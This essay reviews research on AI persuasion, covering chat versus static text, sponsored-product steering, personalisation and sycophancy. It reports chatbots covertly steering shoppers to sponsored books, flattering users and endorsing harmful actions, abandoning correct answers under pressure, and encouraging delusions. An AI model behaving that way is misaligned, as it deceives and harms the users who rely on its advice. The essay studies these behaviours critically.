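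Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, did the reverse, keeping the conversation but reducing the information in it. They compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. Even after about eight hours of coaching, the debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and reply length, its lead disappeared. It still had as many exchanges with each person, but it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

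So about four of the AI's roughly 14 points came from the quantity or speed of its information. The other ten include any effect of replying, as well as the effect those 12 claims would have had in print. *Just the Facts* found that shorter replies worked just as well. That seems at odds with an effect of quantity or speed, but the shorter conversations still contained two-thirds of the usual number of claims.

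The debating experiments are also relevant to whether adults can weigh what they read and reject it. Participants could challenge anything the AI or the debaters told them, yet their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (the correlation was 0.05). Being able to ask questions doesn't seem to have helped them much in spotting errors. People who only read a page might have done no better, but the experiments didn't include such a group.

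A trial about cancer screening is closer to ordinary advice. For *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) recruited 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never had the screening. Some read a leaflet by experts, some read a single AI message, and others talked to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people voice their own reasons to change. The message and the chatbot were both tailored to the person's age and gender. On a 100-point scale, participants' intention to take a stool test rose by about 13 or 14 points with either kind of AI and by 7.5 with the leaflet. Neither kind of AI increased the intention to have a colonoscopy more than the leaflet did.

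The chatbot had no significant advantage over the single message, although people spent three minutes longer with it. For the stool test, the result is compatible with the chatbot being almost five points better or three points worse, so it doesn't prove that the two are equally good. The chatbot also spent most of its time explaining facts and hardly ever explored people's values, so a more skilful one might have done better. Sehgal and colleagues mention another chatbot, designed to promote the HPV vaccine, that failed to beat a factsheet when people spent the same time on each.

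Two smaller experiments give little reason to think longer attention explains much. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), 194 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to explore a debated topic. The chatbot users spent longer but gained no more new arguments and reasoned no better about their views. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) presented the same information about sustainable behaviour in different formats. The chat made the subject feel more important than an essay did, but 29% of people reported a change in their intention to act with each format.

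Pooled results don't yet settle whether chat persuades more than static text. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combines 12 results from seven publications, but those results compare AI with human persuaders.

### When the chatbot is selling something

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

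| Condition | What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | A search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chat, placement | A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat, persuasion | A chatbot with instructions to steer shoppers towards sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Chat, persuasion, explicit | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
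| Chat, persuasion, subtle | A chatbot with instructions to steer shoppers and hide it | 40.7% |

The condition names can mislead. "Explicit" means that shoppers knew about the promotion, not that the chatbot pushed harder.

The share of participants who chose sponsored books was nearly three times as high with the persuasive chatbot as with the search engine, a difference of 38.8 percentage points. But switching from search to chat accounts for only 4.4 of those points, and that difference could be due to chance. The other 34.4 appeared when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. The experiment is therefore not evidence that conversation triples a seller's influence.

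The experiment can't show how many of the 34.4 points came from conversation, because no group used a search engine whose listings contained the same sales talk. The tactics most strongly associated with success were adding caveats to the unsponsored books and describing them flatly. A catalogue writer could do both, so print would probably achieve some of the same effect. But the chatbot also linked books to what the shopper had asked for, which a printed catalogue couldn't do.

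Only 22.3% of shoppers who used the openly persuasive chatbot noticed any bias, and the warning and labels didn't significantly reduce its influence. These findings are a good reason to hold a company responsible for secretly instructing its chatbot to favour a sponsor, but a weaker reason for a special rule about conversation, since slanting a catalogue in the same way is much the same thing.

### From paid arguments to ordinary advice

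Most of these participants were paid and talked to a model instructed to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much that matters. They recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, one group's version quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary). A single openly persuasive conversation, held with another group at the end, moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much.

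The covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject, so it rarely had the chance to argue. That is reassuring about secret propaganda but less reassuring about advice, because someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible has already raised the subject and wants an answer.

A more important limitation is that the models in these experiments were told to persuade. An ordinary chatbot has no assigned side on whether a mushroom is edible, so it has less reason to argue for one answer, though it may favour what the user already believes. The experiments show how persuasive conversation can be when someone wants it to persuade, but they probably overstate how strongly a chatbot argues when it is only answering a question.

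Opinions are also a poor guide to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 UK adults talked to models about real petitions or about something neutral. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the share who signed by 16.2 points. Leading people through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

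These differences are small, and nobody in the experiments read a static appeal, but they leave open the possibility that conversation adds more to action than to opinion, since it is easier to draw out commitments in conversation than on a page. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. The Japanese forager was in a similar position, because he already thought he had picked shiitake or oyster mushrooms and needed only encouragement.

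People may be more careful about what they eat than about signing a petition, which takes little effort. But persuasion experiments are often discounted because the effects fade, and that reason hardly applies to advice about foraging. In the experiments with debaters, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. That drop matters a lot for predicting how someone will vote next year, but much less for a forager, who usually eats the mushrooms within a day or two.

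### Correcting a misreading

The resistance that answering back overcomes may rest on a mistake. If a mushroom forager tells a chatbot "no ring, so it must be the edible one", the chatbot can ask whether the ring might have come off. A field guide can't do this, so defenders of parity can fairly count conversation in a chatbot's favour.

The conspiracy experiments support them up to a point. Those participants had drawn false conclusions from their evidence, and the AI's replies moved many of them towards the truth. Dialogue probably moved them 2.8 points further than a single message did. But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that AI conversations can also lead people into such beliefs, so the ability to answer objections helps a source whether or not it is right.

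Persuasion experiments can't show which of these happens more often when people ask for advice, because the researchers decide in advance what the model will argue. A better test would give everyone an accurate but easily misread page about identifying a mushroom, let half ask a chatbot about it, and count how many in each group identify the mushroom correctly. If the readers without a chatbot made more mistakes, a law that pushed developers to replace conversation with fixed text would cause some poisonings, though it was meant to prevent them.

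## What knowing about the reader adds

If the television viewer who burned his numb feet with hot rice had first told a chatbot about his neuropathy, the chatbot could have tailored its advice in three ways.

It could have signalled that the advice was meant for him by saying "Since you have neuropathy, here is a remedy for your feet" and then recommending the hot rice. It could have matched his style, answering short, blunt messages with short, blunt replies. Or it could have fitted the content to his situation and told him to keep hot things away from feet that can't feel a burn. Any of these can make advice more persuasive, but only fitting the content can make it more correct. A familiar style may make advice easier to understand, whether the advice is good or bad.

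Researchers often use the word "tailoring" for all three. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* (Hawkins, Kreuter and colleagues, 2008) defines it as creating individualised communications that are expected to have larger intended effects. That definition concerns influence and doesn't mention accuracy. When researchers report that tailoring "works", they have usually found that people did more of what the sender wanted.

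A message can also mention someone's circumstances without using them. In June 2026, OpenAI launched a personal finance feature in ChatGPT that stores "financial memories". *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) describes OpenAI's launch example, which compares a generic answer about saving money with a personalised one. The personalised answer mentions the user's location and salary, but both recommend spending less and automating savings.

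### Tailored leaflets

Health researchers were tailoring advice long before chatbots. People filled in a questionnaire, and a computer used their answers to produce a letter or leaflet about exercise, diet or screening. Noar, Benac and Harris (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed materials, with 58,454 participants in total, in *Does tailoring matter?*. The average correlation between tailoring and behaviour change was 0.074, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If half of all participants changed their behaviour, a correlation of that size would mean that about 54 in 100 people changed with tailored material and 46 in 100 changed without it.

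The measured benefit of tailoring depends on what the comparison group received. Hao, Goetze and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity*, pooled 18 trials involving people who had a long-term illness or were at risk of one. The average person who got tailored messages increased their activity more than about 61% of those who got no information, but more than only 56% of those who got general information. (A figure of 50% would mean no difference, and the standardised effects were 0.29 and 0.16.) The contrast was starker in *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, where tailored messages did significantly better than no exercise message in all six trials that tested this, but significantly better than a generic message in only one of six. Much of the apparent benefit of tailoring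 therefore comes from sending people any message at all.

A small effect can still be worthwhile when it takes only a computer-generated letter to achieve. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports a result from a pooled analysis of 88 studies, in which 56% of women who got tailored messages kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups.

Tailored leaflets may work partly because people read more of them. Smit, Linn and colleagues (2024) explain that tailored messages prompt readers to relate the content to themselves. *Characterizing Periodic Messaging Interventions Across Health Behaviors and Media* describes a trial in which people read more of a tailored letter than of a generic one. Someone who has asked a chatbot a question already wants to read the answer, so this advantage is probably smaller in conversation.

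Repetition also seems to matter. In a trial about fruit and vegetables covered by the same review, tailoring added nothing when people got one mailing but helped when they got four. The pooled analysis of 88 studies, *A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010), found that effects shrank after a programme ended. Programmes that kept updating their information about each person did better over time than those that asked only once. However, *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum* notes that a later analysis of web programmes found no advantage from updating, probably because the updated programmes mostly dealt with chronic conditions, where behaviour is harder to change.

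### Debates with and without personal data

Language models made it easy to tailor a message to anyone on any subject, but early results conflicted on whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages ChatGPT had written to suit people's personality or politics seemed more persuasive than untailored ones and increased willingness to pay or donate. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) reported that tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make them more persuasive, but noted that they had tested only one model and one way of prompting it.

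In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a political or social question in writing for ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

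People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent than people who debated a human without the data. In a simpler analysis, the difference was about 0.36 points on the five-point scale. This comparison both replaces a human with an AI and adds personal data, so the 81.2% doesn't measure the effect of personalisation alone. Human debaters who received the same data did no better than those who didn't.

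Isolating the effect of personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it. The original article called that difference significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this was a calculation error. Personal data raised GPT-4's odds of persuading someone by an estimated 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so the data may have more than doubled the odds or had no effect. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, which cites the 81.2% figure, sensibly warns against applying any such effect size to health. In the much larger British experiments on political persuasion, personalisation added less than half a point out of 100.

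### Citing someone's job, income or age

Later experiments varied the kind of tailoring. In the flood-defence experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave every version of their assistant the same arguments against the experts. The tailored version introduced its explanation with "Let me explain it based on your background in [the participant's job or hobby]" and then used analogies from that field. Tailoring alone made the assistant about seven points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and warmth alone, in the form of praise and emojis, had about the same effect. An assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as one with neither.

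The analogies made no detectable difference to what people decided. With every version, 54% to 60% of participants who had first approved the experts' budget later rejected it. The analogies made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, which may have diluted the argument.

Rahman and colleagues found a much larger effect. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as investments, discuss the ranking with an AI, then rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance by rotation, regardless of the person's needs. For half of the participants, the AI matched its tone, punctuation and reply length to their personality. For another half, chosen independently of the first group, it tied every reply to a fact about the person's life, such as their occupation, income or household.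 The evidence about the companies was the same for everyone.

When the AI cited people's circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. For matching personality, the figures were 53.3% and 40.8%, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. People whose circumstances the AI cited felt more influenced by it, but they didn't rate it as more trustworthy or its advice as more correct. A developer relying on satisfaction scores would probably miss this kind of influence.

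Despite the 24-point difference, personal details may only be enough to decide a close call between investments, not to persuade anyone to drop a firm view. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the AI's preferences by about 27 points whether or not it cited their circumstances. Rahman and colleagues had also deliberately chosen companies that people could reasonably rank in any order.

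Tailoring a message to the wrong person can backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people short posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone quite different. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

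In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones, and mistargeted posts raised less. In the second, with 642 people, readers gave an average of 13.7% of the bonus to each correctly tailored post, 11.1% to each generic post and 11.0% to each mistargeted one. In both experiments, readers rated mistargeted AI posts as less persuasive than generic AI posts, but mistargeting made no such difference to posts written by people.

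### Five days of memory

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied tailoring over a longer period. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the control version received neither. As the days went on, people felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful, but these increases were about the same for all three versions.

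After the first conversation, users of both personalised versions were less inclined than the control group to take the chatbot's advice. The memory version had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise probably caused its users' reluctance. The gap narrowed over the week for users whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile. Self-disclosure increased faster among users of the memory version than in the control group, which would give a chatbot more information for tailoring its advice later.

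After the last conversation, participants did a task that tested overreliance. An AI suggested alternative uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants thought that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Neither kind of personalisation significantly increased the number of impossible suggestions they accepted. The estimated increases were 0.12 and 0.17 suggestions, though the results do not rule out an increase of about 0.5. Users of the memory version accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, but this finding was exploratory and needs replication.

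### Why the results conflict

| Experiment | Information used | Compared with | Time with the source | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues (debates) | Demographics and politics | GPT-4 without the data, and human debaters | One ten-minute debate | Agreement with a proposition |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job or studies, and hobbies | The same assistant without them | One conversation | Confidence in experts, and a budget decision |
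| Rahman and colleagues | Personality, or circumstances and values | The same AI without them | One conversation of up to ten minutes | Ranking of three companies |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic and mistargeted posts | Six short posts | Share of a ten-cent bonus |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Earlier conversations, or a questionnaire | The same chatbot without either | Five conversations over five days | Closeness, disclosure and suggestions accepted |

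One likely reason for the conflict is that some personal facts are relevant to the decision and others aren't. Someone's age and income are good reasons to prefer one investment to another, but a love of gardening is irrelevant to a flood-defence budget. Yazan and colleagues cite a similar argument by Teeny and Matz, who say that tailoring to a trait shouldn't persuade people who attach no importance to it.

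The control groups also differ. Even the least tailored AI in the investment experiment received each person's first ranking and their reasons for it, so it could answer their actual objections, whereas the flood-defence assistant didn't know what the person had decided. "Untailored" therefore means quite different things in the two experiments, and a comparison with a human opponent is different again.

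A single conversation could underestimate the effect of tailoring, because people who dislike a chatbot that seems to know them may get used to it, as the five-day experiment suggests. It could also overestimate the effect if people stop noticing the personal touches over time. Even five days is short compared with the months of history a chatbot may store.

Untailored assistants were already persuasive, and in the British experiments instructions to use facts made more difference than personal data did. The experiments as a whole therefore don't support the belief that tailoring is the main danger of AI advice. The investment experiment is the strongest evidence for concern, and it is relevant to anyone choosing between several reasonable options. But it involved 240 people and one kind of decision, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone treats 24 points as typical.

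The experiments also provide very little evidence about the benefits of tailoring. In all but the five-day experiment, tailoring could not make the message more correct, because the researchers had fixed the position, the recommendation or the charity in advance. In the five-day experiment, tailoring could have improved the relationship advice, but Akbulut and colleagues asked users only how competent and appropriate the chatbot seemed, which doesn't measure whether its advice was good. A law that stopped chatbots from using personal information might make some of them less persuasive, but it would also prevent the warning about hot rice and numb feet.

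### A wrong answer that seems to fit

Personalised advice can remove a reader's reason to doubt it, a problem that measures of average persuasiveness may miss. Suppose a web page says that tiredness is usually due to stress. A reader who has also lost weight has an obvious reason to doubt that this applies to them, since the page's author didn't know about the weight loss. Now suppose a chatbot says "given your tiredness and weight loss, this sounds like stress". This answer may be just as wrong as the page, but the reader no longer has that reason to doubt it, because it appears to have taken the worrying symptom into account.

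Advice that seems to fit the reader could do harm even if tailoring makes it only slightly more persuasive on average, because the apparent fit would matter most to people who were about to decide that general advice didn't apply to them and see a doctor. They may be a small share of those who ask.

None of these experiments directly tests whether a wrong answer is harder to discount when it cites the person's own symptoms. The overreliance task comes closest because some of the suggestions were definitely wrong, but they concerned a household item, and nothing about the participant's life made them seem more suitable. In the investment experiment, the AI made an arbitrary ranking seem to suit people by connecting it to their real circumstances, but no ranking was wrong. A direct test would give people the same mistaken explanation of their symptoms, on a page or in a chat, with or without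 their own details, and count how many still sought a second opinion.

In the charity experiments, readers responded less well to AI posts aimed at someone else. This offers only limited reassurance, because people know their own age and religion and can easily spot that kind of mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot what a symptom means usually can't tell whether it has drawn the right conclusion.

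One way to tell whether advice really fits a person or only appears to is to change a fact that should matter and see whether the advice changes. In the investment experiment, the advice would not have changed, because the AI had to defend its assigned ranking whatever the person's income. Developers could run this check on thousands of questions before releasing a model. A user with numb feet could try it by asking again in a new chat, with memory turned off and no mention of the neuropathy. If the chatbot recommends hot rice both times, the first answer cited his condition without taking it into account.

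## Advice that bends towards the user's view

A chatbot is sycophantic if it tends to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. We can test whether advice fits the person by changing a fact that should matter, such as the numb feet, but to test for sycophancy we keep the facts the same and change only what the user wants to hear. For example, a forager could send a chatbot the same photo twice, first asking what the mushroom is and then saying it must be a shiitake. If the chatbot regularly names another species the first time but agrees with the forager the second time, it is sycophantic.

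A sycophantic answer responds to the person's opinions and hopes, which have no effect on whether a mushroom is poisonous. This differs from tailoring advice to facts about the person, such as a damaged liver. It also differs from kindness, which concerns how a source delivers an answer. A doctor can break bad news gently without changing the diagnosis.

Honest agreement is hard to tell apart from sycophancy. If a forager correctly identifies a mushroom as a shiitake, a flatterer and an honest expert will both agree. Their replies differ only when the forager is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) therefore counts only agreement with a false belief as sycophancy. Other researchers also count agreement with correct statements, which they call "progressive" sycophancy, so rates from different experiments often aren't comparable.

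A chatbot can be sycophantic while contradicting the user. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what was right for you," it disagrees with their statement but gives them the reassurance they were probably hoping for.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually rely on human feedback in post-training, the same stage that can make a model more persuasive. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, while limiting how far it drifts from its earlier behaviour. If raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model gives those answers higher scores and the chatbot learns to agree.

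Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a small bias can grow. Suppose a chatbot can only agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and that before this stage of training it agrees 30% of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. One unit of training pressure then multiplies the chatbot's odds of agreeing by 1.5, raising its rate to 39%. Three units raise it to 59%, about the same as the raters' 60%, and further training would take it higher. But a chatbot that agreed only 1% of the time would reach just 3% after three units, so this kind of training should do most damage where the model was already unsure.

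In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT openly fawning (The AI Downside, *Why AI Agrees With You*, 2026). Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that the training had given too much weight to short-term signs of user approval.

A printed book can't adjust to its reader in this way, because its text is fixed before anyone reads it. Readers' approval does affect the next book, since authors pander and publishers drop authors who don't sell, but that feedback is slow and reflects readers in general. If two sisters quarrel and buy the same guide to family disputes, they read the same advice, which will probably disappoint at least one of them. If each describes the quarrel to a chatbot, it can tell each of them that she was right.

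### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done and how that endorsement affects people. The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026 and includes a third experiment in addition to the two in their 2025 preprint of the same title.

The researchers tested the models on three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human answers to these endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the person asking in every case, but the models sided with that person 51% of the time. The third contained 6,560 statements about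 potentially harmful actions, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document. Typically only 1,432 of a model's replies to these were explicitly for or against the action, and on average 47% of such replies endorsed it. In one case from the forum, someone had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*, reports that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the litterer "commendable" for looking for a bin.

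News reports often repeat that AI affirmed users "49% more often" than people did, a figure that is easy to misread. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, it covers the general requests and the Reddit posts together. The human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and nothing can be 49% more than zero, so the figure must be a gap in percentage points.

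The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheng and colleagues chose only posts that people had judged against the poster, so every mistake a model made favoured the poster. According to the preprint, the models had to reply with only "guilty" or "not guilty", and random answers would also have sided with the poster half the time. The general requests are better evidence because some human answers supported the user's action and others opposed it. The rate for these requests still counts only replies that were explicitly for or against the action, typically 885 of the 3,027, although other ways of counting gave the same pattern.

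The human answers to the general requests came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, so this is close to a direct comparison between chatbots and published advice. The published advice was much less flattering. Friends might have been as flattering as the chatbots, but the comparison didn't include them.

In the experiments, some participants got a reply that endorsed the user's behaviour and others got one that condemned it. The table shows how much higher or lower the first group scored than the second on scales from 1 to 7.

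| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one reply about an imagined conflict, in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Read one reply about an imagined conflict, labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

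Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source 6% to 9% more. In the two experiments without a human label, they were also 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. A company that trains its chatbot on satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore reward the behaviour that made people less willing to apologise.

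A warm tone made no difference to how right people felt they were, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI. So making chatbots sound colder or labelling them more clearly would probably not help much.

These experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery, because none had a neutral group. In the live chats, researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse, and the criticism may have made people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Nobody knew who had actually been in the right in the disputes discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been justifiably confident.

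The two larger effects appeared among people who read a single prepared reply, so flattering text can affect readers without a conversation. A printed column telling the same readers that they had done nothing wrong might have had much the same effect. But a columnist who thinks the letter-writer behaved badly will usually say so, whereas a sycophantic chatbot gives that reassurance to anyone who wants it.

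### Memory and long conversations

Memory gives a chatbot more of the user's views to agree with. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models each student's history, or a memory profile summarising it, and asked for advice on ten conflicts adapted from the same Reddit forum. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

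Adding a memory profile raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 30% without any history), 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The rate did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Nothing in the profiles made the behaviour in these conflicts more acceptable. For the three models that changed, the full conversation history had a much smaller effect, between 2 and 12 points. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, mattered more than the information in it. If they are right, developers could reduce the effect by rewriting the instruction, without removing the memory.

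The length of a conversation seems to affect sycophancy less than its content does. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Prasad ran 80,433 trials on six models and found that length reliably affected sycophancy only in the smaller ones. Whether earlier messages contained agreement or correction had a substantially larger effect.

But long conversations may have other dangers. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and examined how newer models would have replied at each point. When they added 350 earlier messages to chats in which the user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made GPT-5.4 more likely to endorse delusions, but had no clear effect on its sycophancy score.

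### When agreement counts as evidence

Sycophancy can also make people more certain of what they already believe. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also inflated people's belief that they were more intelligent and empathetic than average. The one-sided choice of facts shifted people's views, while validation made the conversations enjoyable.

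A chatbot can have this effect without special instructions. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule from number sequences. An ordinary GPT model tended to supply examples that fitted the person's current guess, and people grew more confident in that guess. People who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it about five times as often, because some of those examples contradicted their guess.

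*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically how belief and agreement can reinforce each other. Suppose a user is 50% sure that a safe vaccine is dangerous. Each fact is weak evidence, and a fact that suggests danger is 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the vaccine is dangerous as if it is safe. An impartial chatbot picks facts at random. Since 60% of them point towards safety, the user gradually learns the truth. A sycophantic chatbot finds or invents a fact to support whichever opinion the user has just expressed.

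The user doesn't know this and treats every reply as independent evidence. If they voice the suspicion, the first supporting reply raises their confidence from 50% to 60%. That makes them more likely to voice it again, and a second supporting reply raises it to 69%. After five supporting replies in a row, their confidence reaches 88%, and after twelve it is above 99%.

| Supporting replies in a row | User who thinks the chatbot is impartial | User who knows half its replies are flattery | User who knows all its replies are flattery |
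|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 53% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 66% | 50% |
| 12 | 99% | 83% | 50% |

The chatbot would have given the same reply whether or not the vaccine was dangerous, so the reply is no evidence either way and the last column stays at 50%. The user in the second column reasons correctly about each fact but is mistaken about how the chatbot chose the facts.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The simulated users almost never became 99% sure of a false belief when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it always flattered them. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because a chatbot can mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Making users suspicious of flattery also helped, but they could still be misled. A chatbot that selected true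 facts misled these suspicious users more often than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. A rule that punished only false statements would therefore miss some of the harm.

The simulation shows that careful reasoning isn't a complete defence, but it can't show how often this happens to real people. The simulated users have no friends, doctors or newspapers to consult. On the other hand, the simulated chatbot flatters at a constant rate, while real models tend to agree more with people who sound more certain, which would strengthen the loop.

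Some real cases resemble the simulation. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On a chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He eventually suspected that the chatbot was flattering him, but his delusional spiral continued. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 such cases by early 2026, some of which have led to lawsuits.

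The chat logs are better evidence of what chatbots wrote than of what caused the delusions. The 19 people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) volunteered because they felt chatbots had harmed them, or joined through journalists and the Human Line Project. This sample can't show how common such spirals are, or whether these people would have developed similar beliefs with the help of books and internet forums.

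### Newer models and simple remedies

Newer models have improved on some tests. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o was sycophantic in 35.5% of scored replies and GPT-5.4 in about 21%, although the older GPT-4 Turbo had also scored about 21%. The rate of behaviour that encouraged delusions fell much further, from about 50% for GPT-4o to 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Other companies' models varied widely, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sycophancy rate of the newly tested models, at 37.6%. Moore and colleagues deliberately chose harmful stretches of conversation, so these rates don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary chats.

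Newer models still give way under pressure. For a November 2026 report, UNESCO and University College London challenged correct answers about climate change from 15 models. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, criticises the report for not giving results for each model. He ran 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only ChatGPT gave way, after he claimed to be a scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank the chatbots reliably.

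The long-term trend is also disputed. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper describing them. Three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) tested 500 medical questions and found that sycophancy varied more between questions than between models. The pooled rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors but between 1.8% and 5.5% for other categories, so a single score for a model can be misleading.

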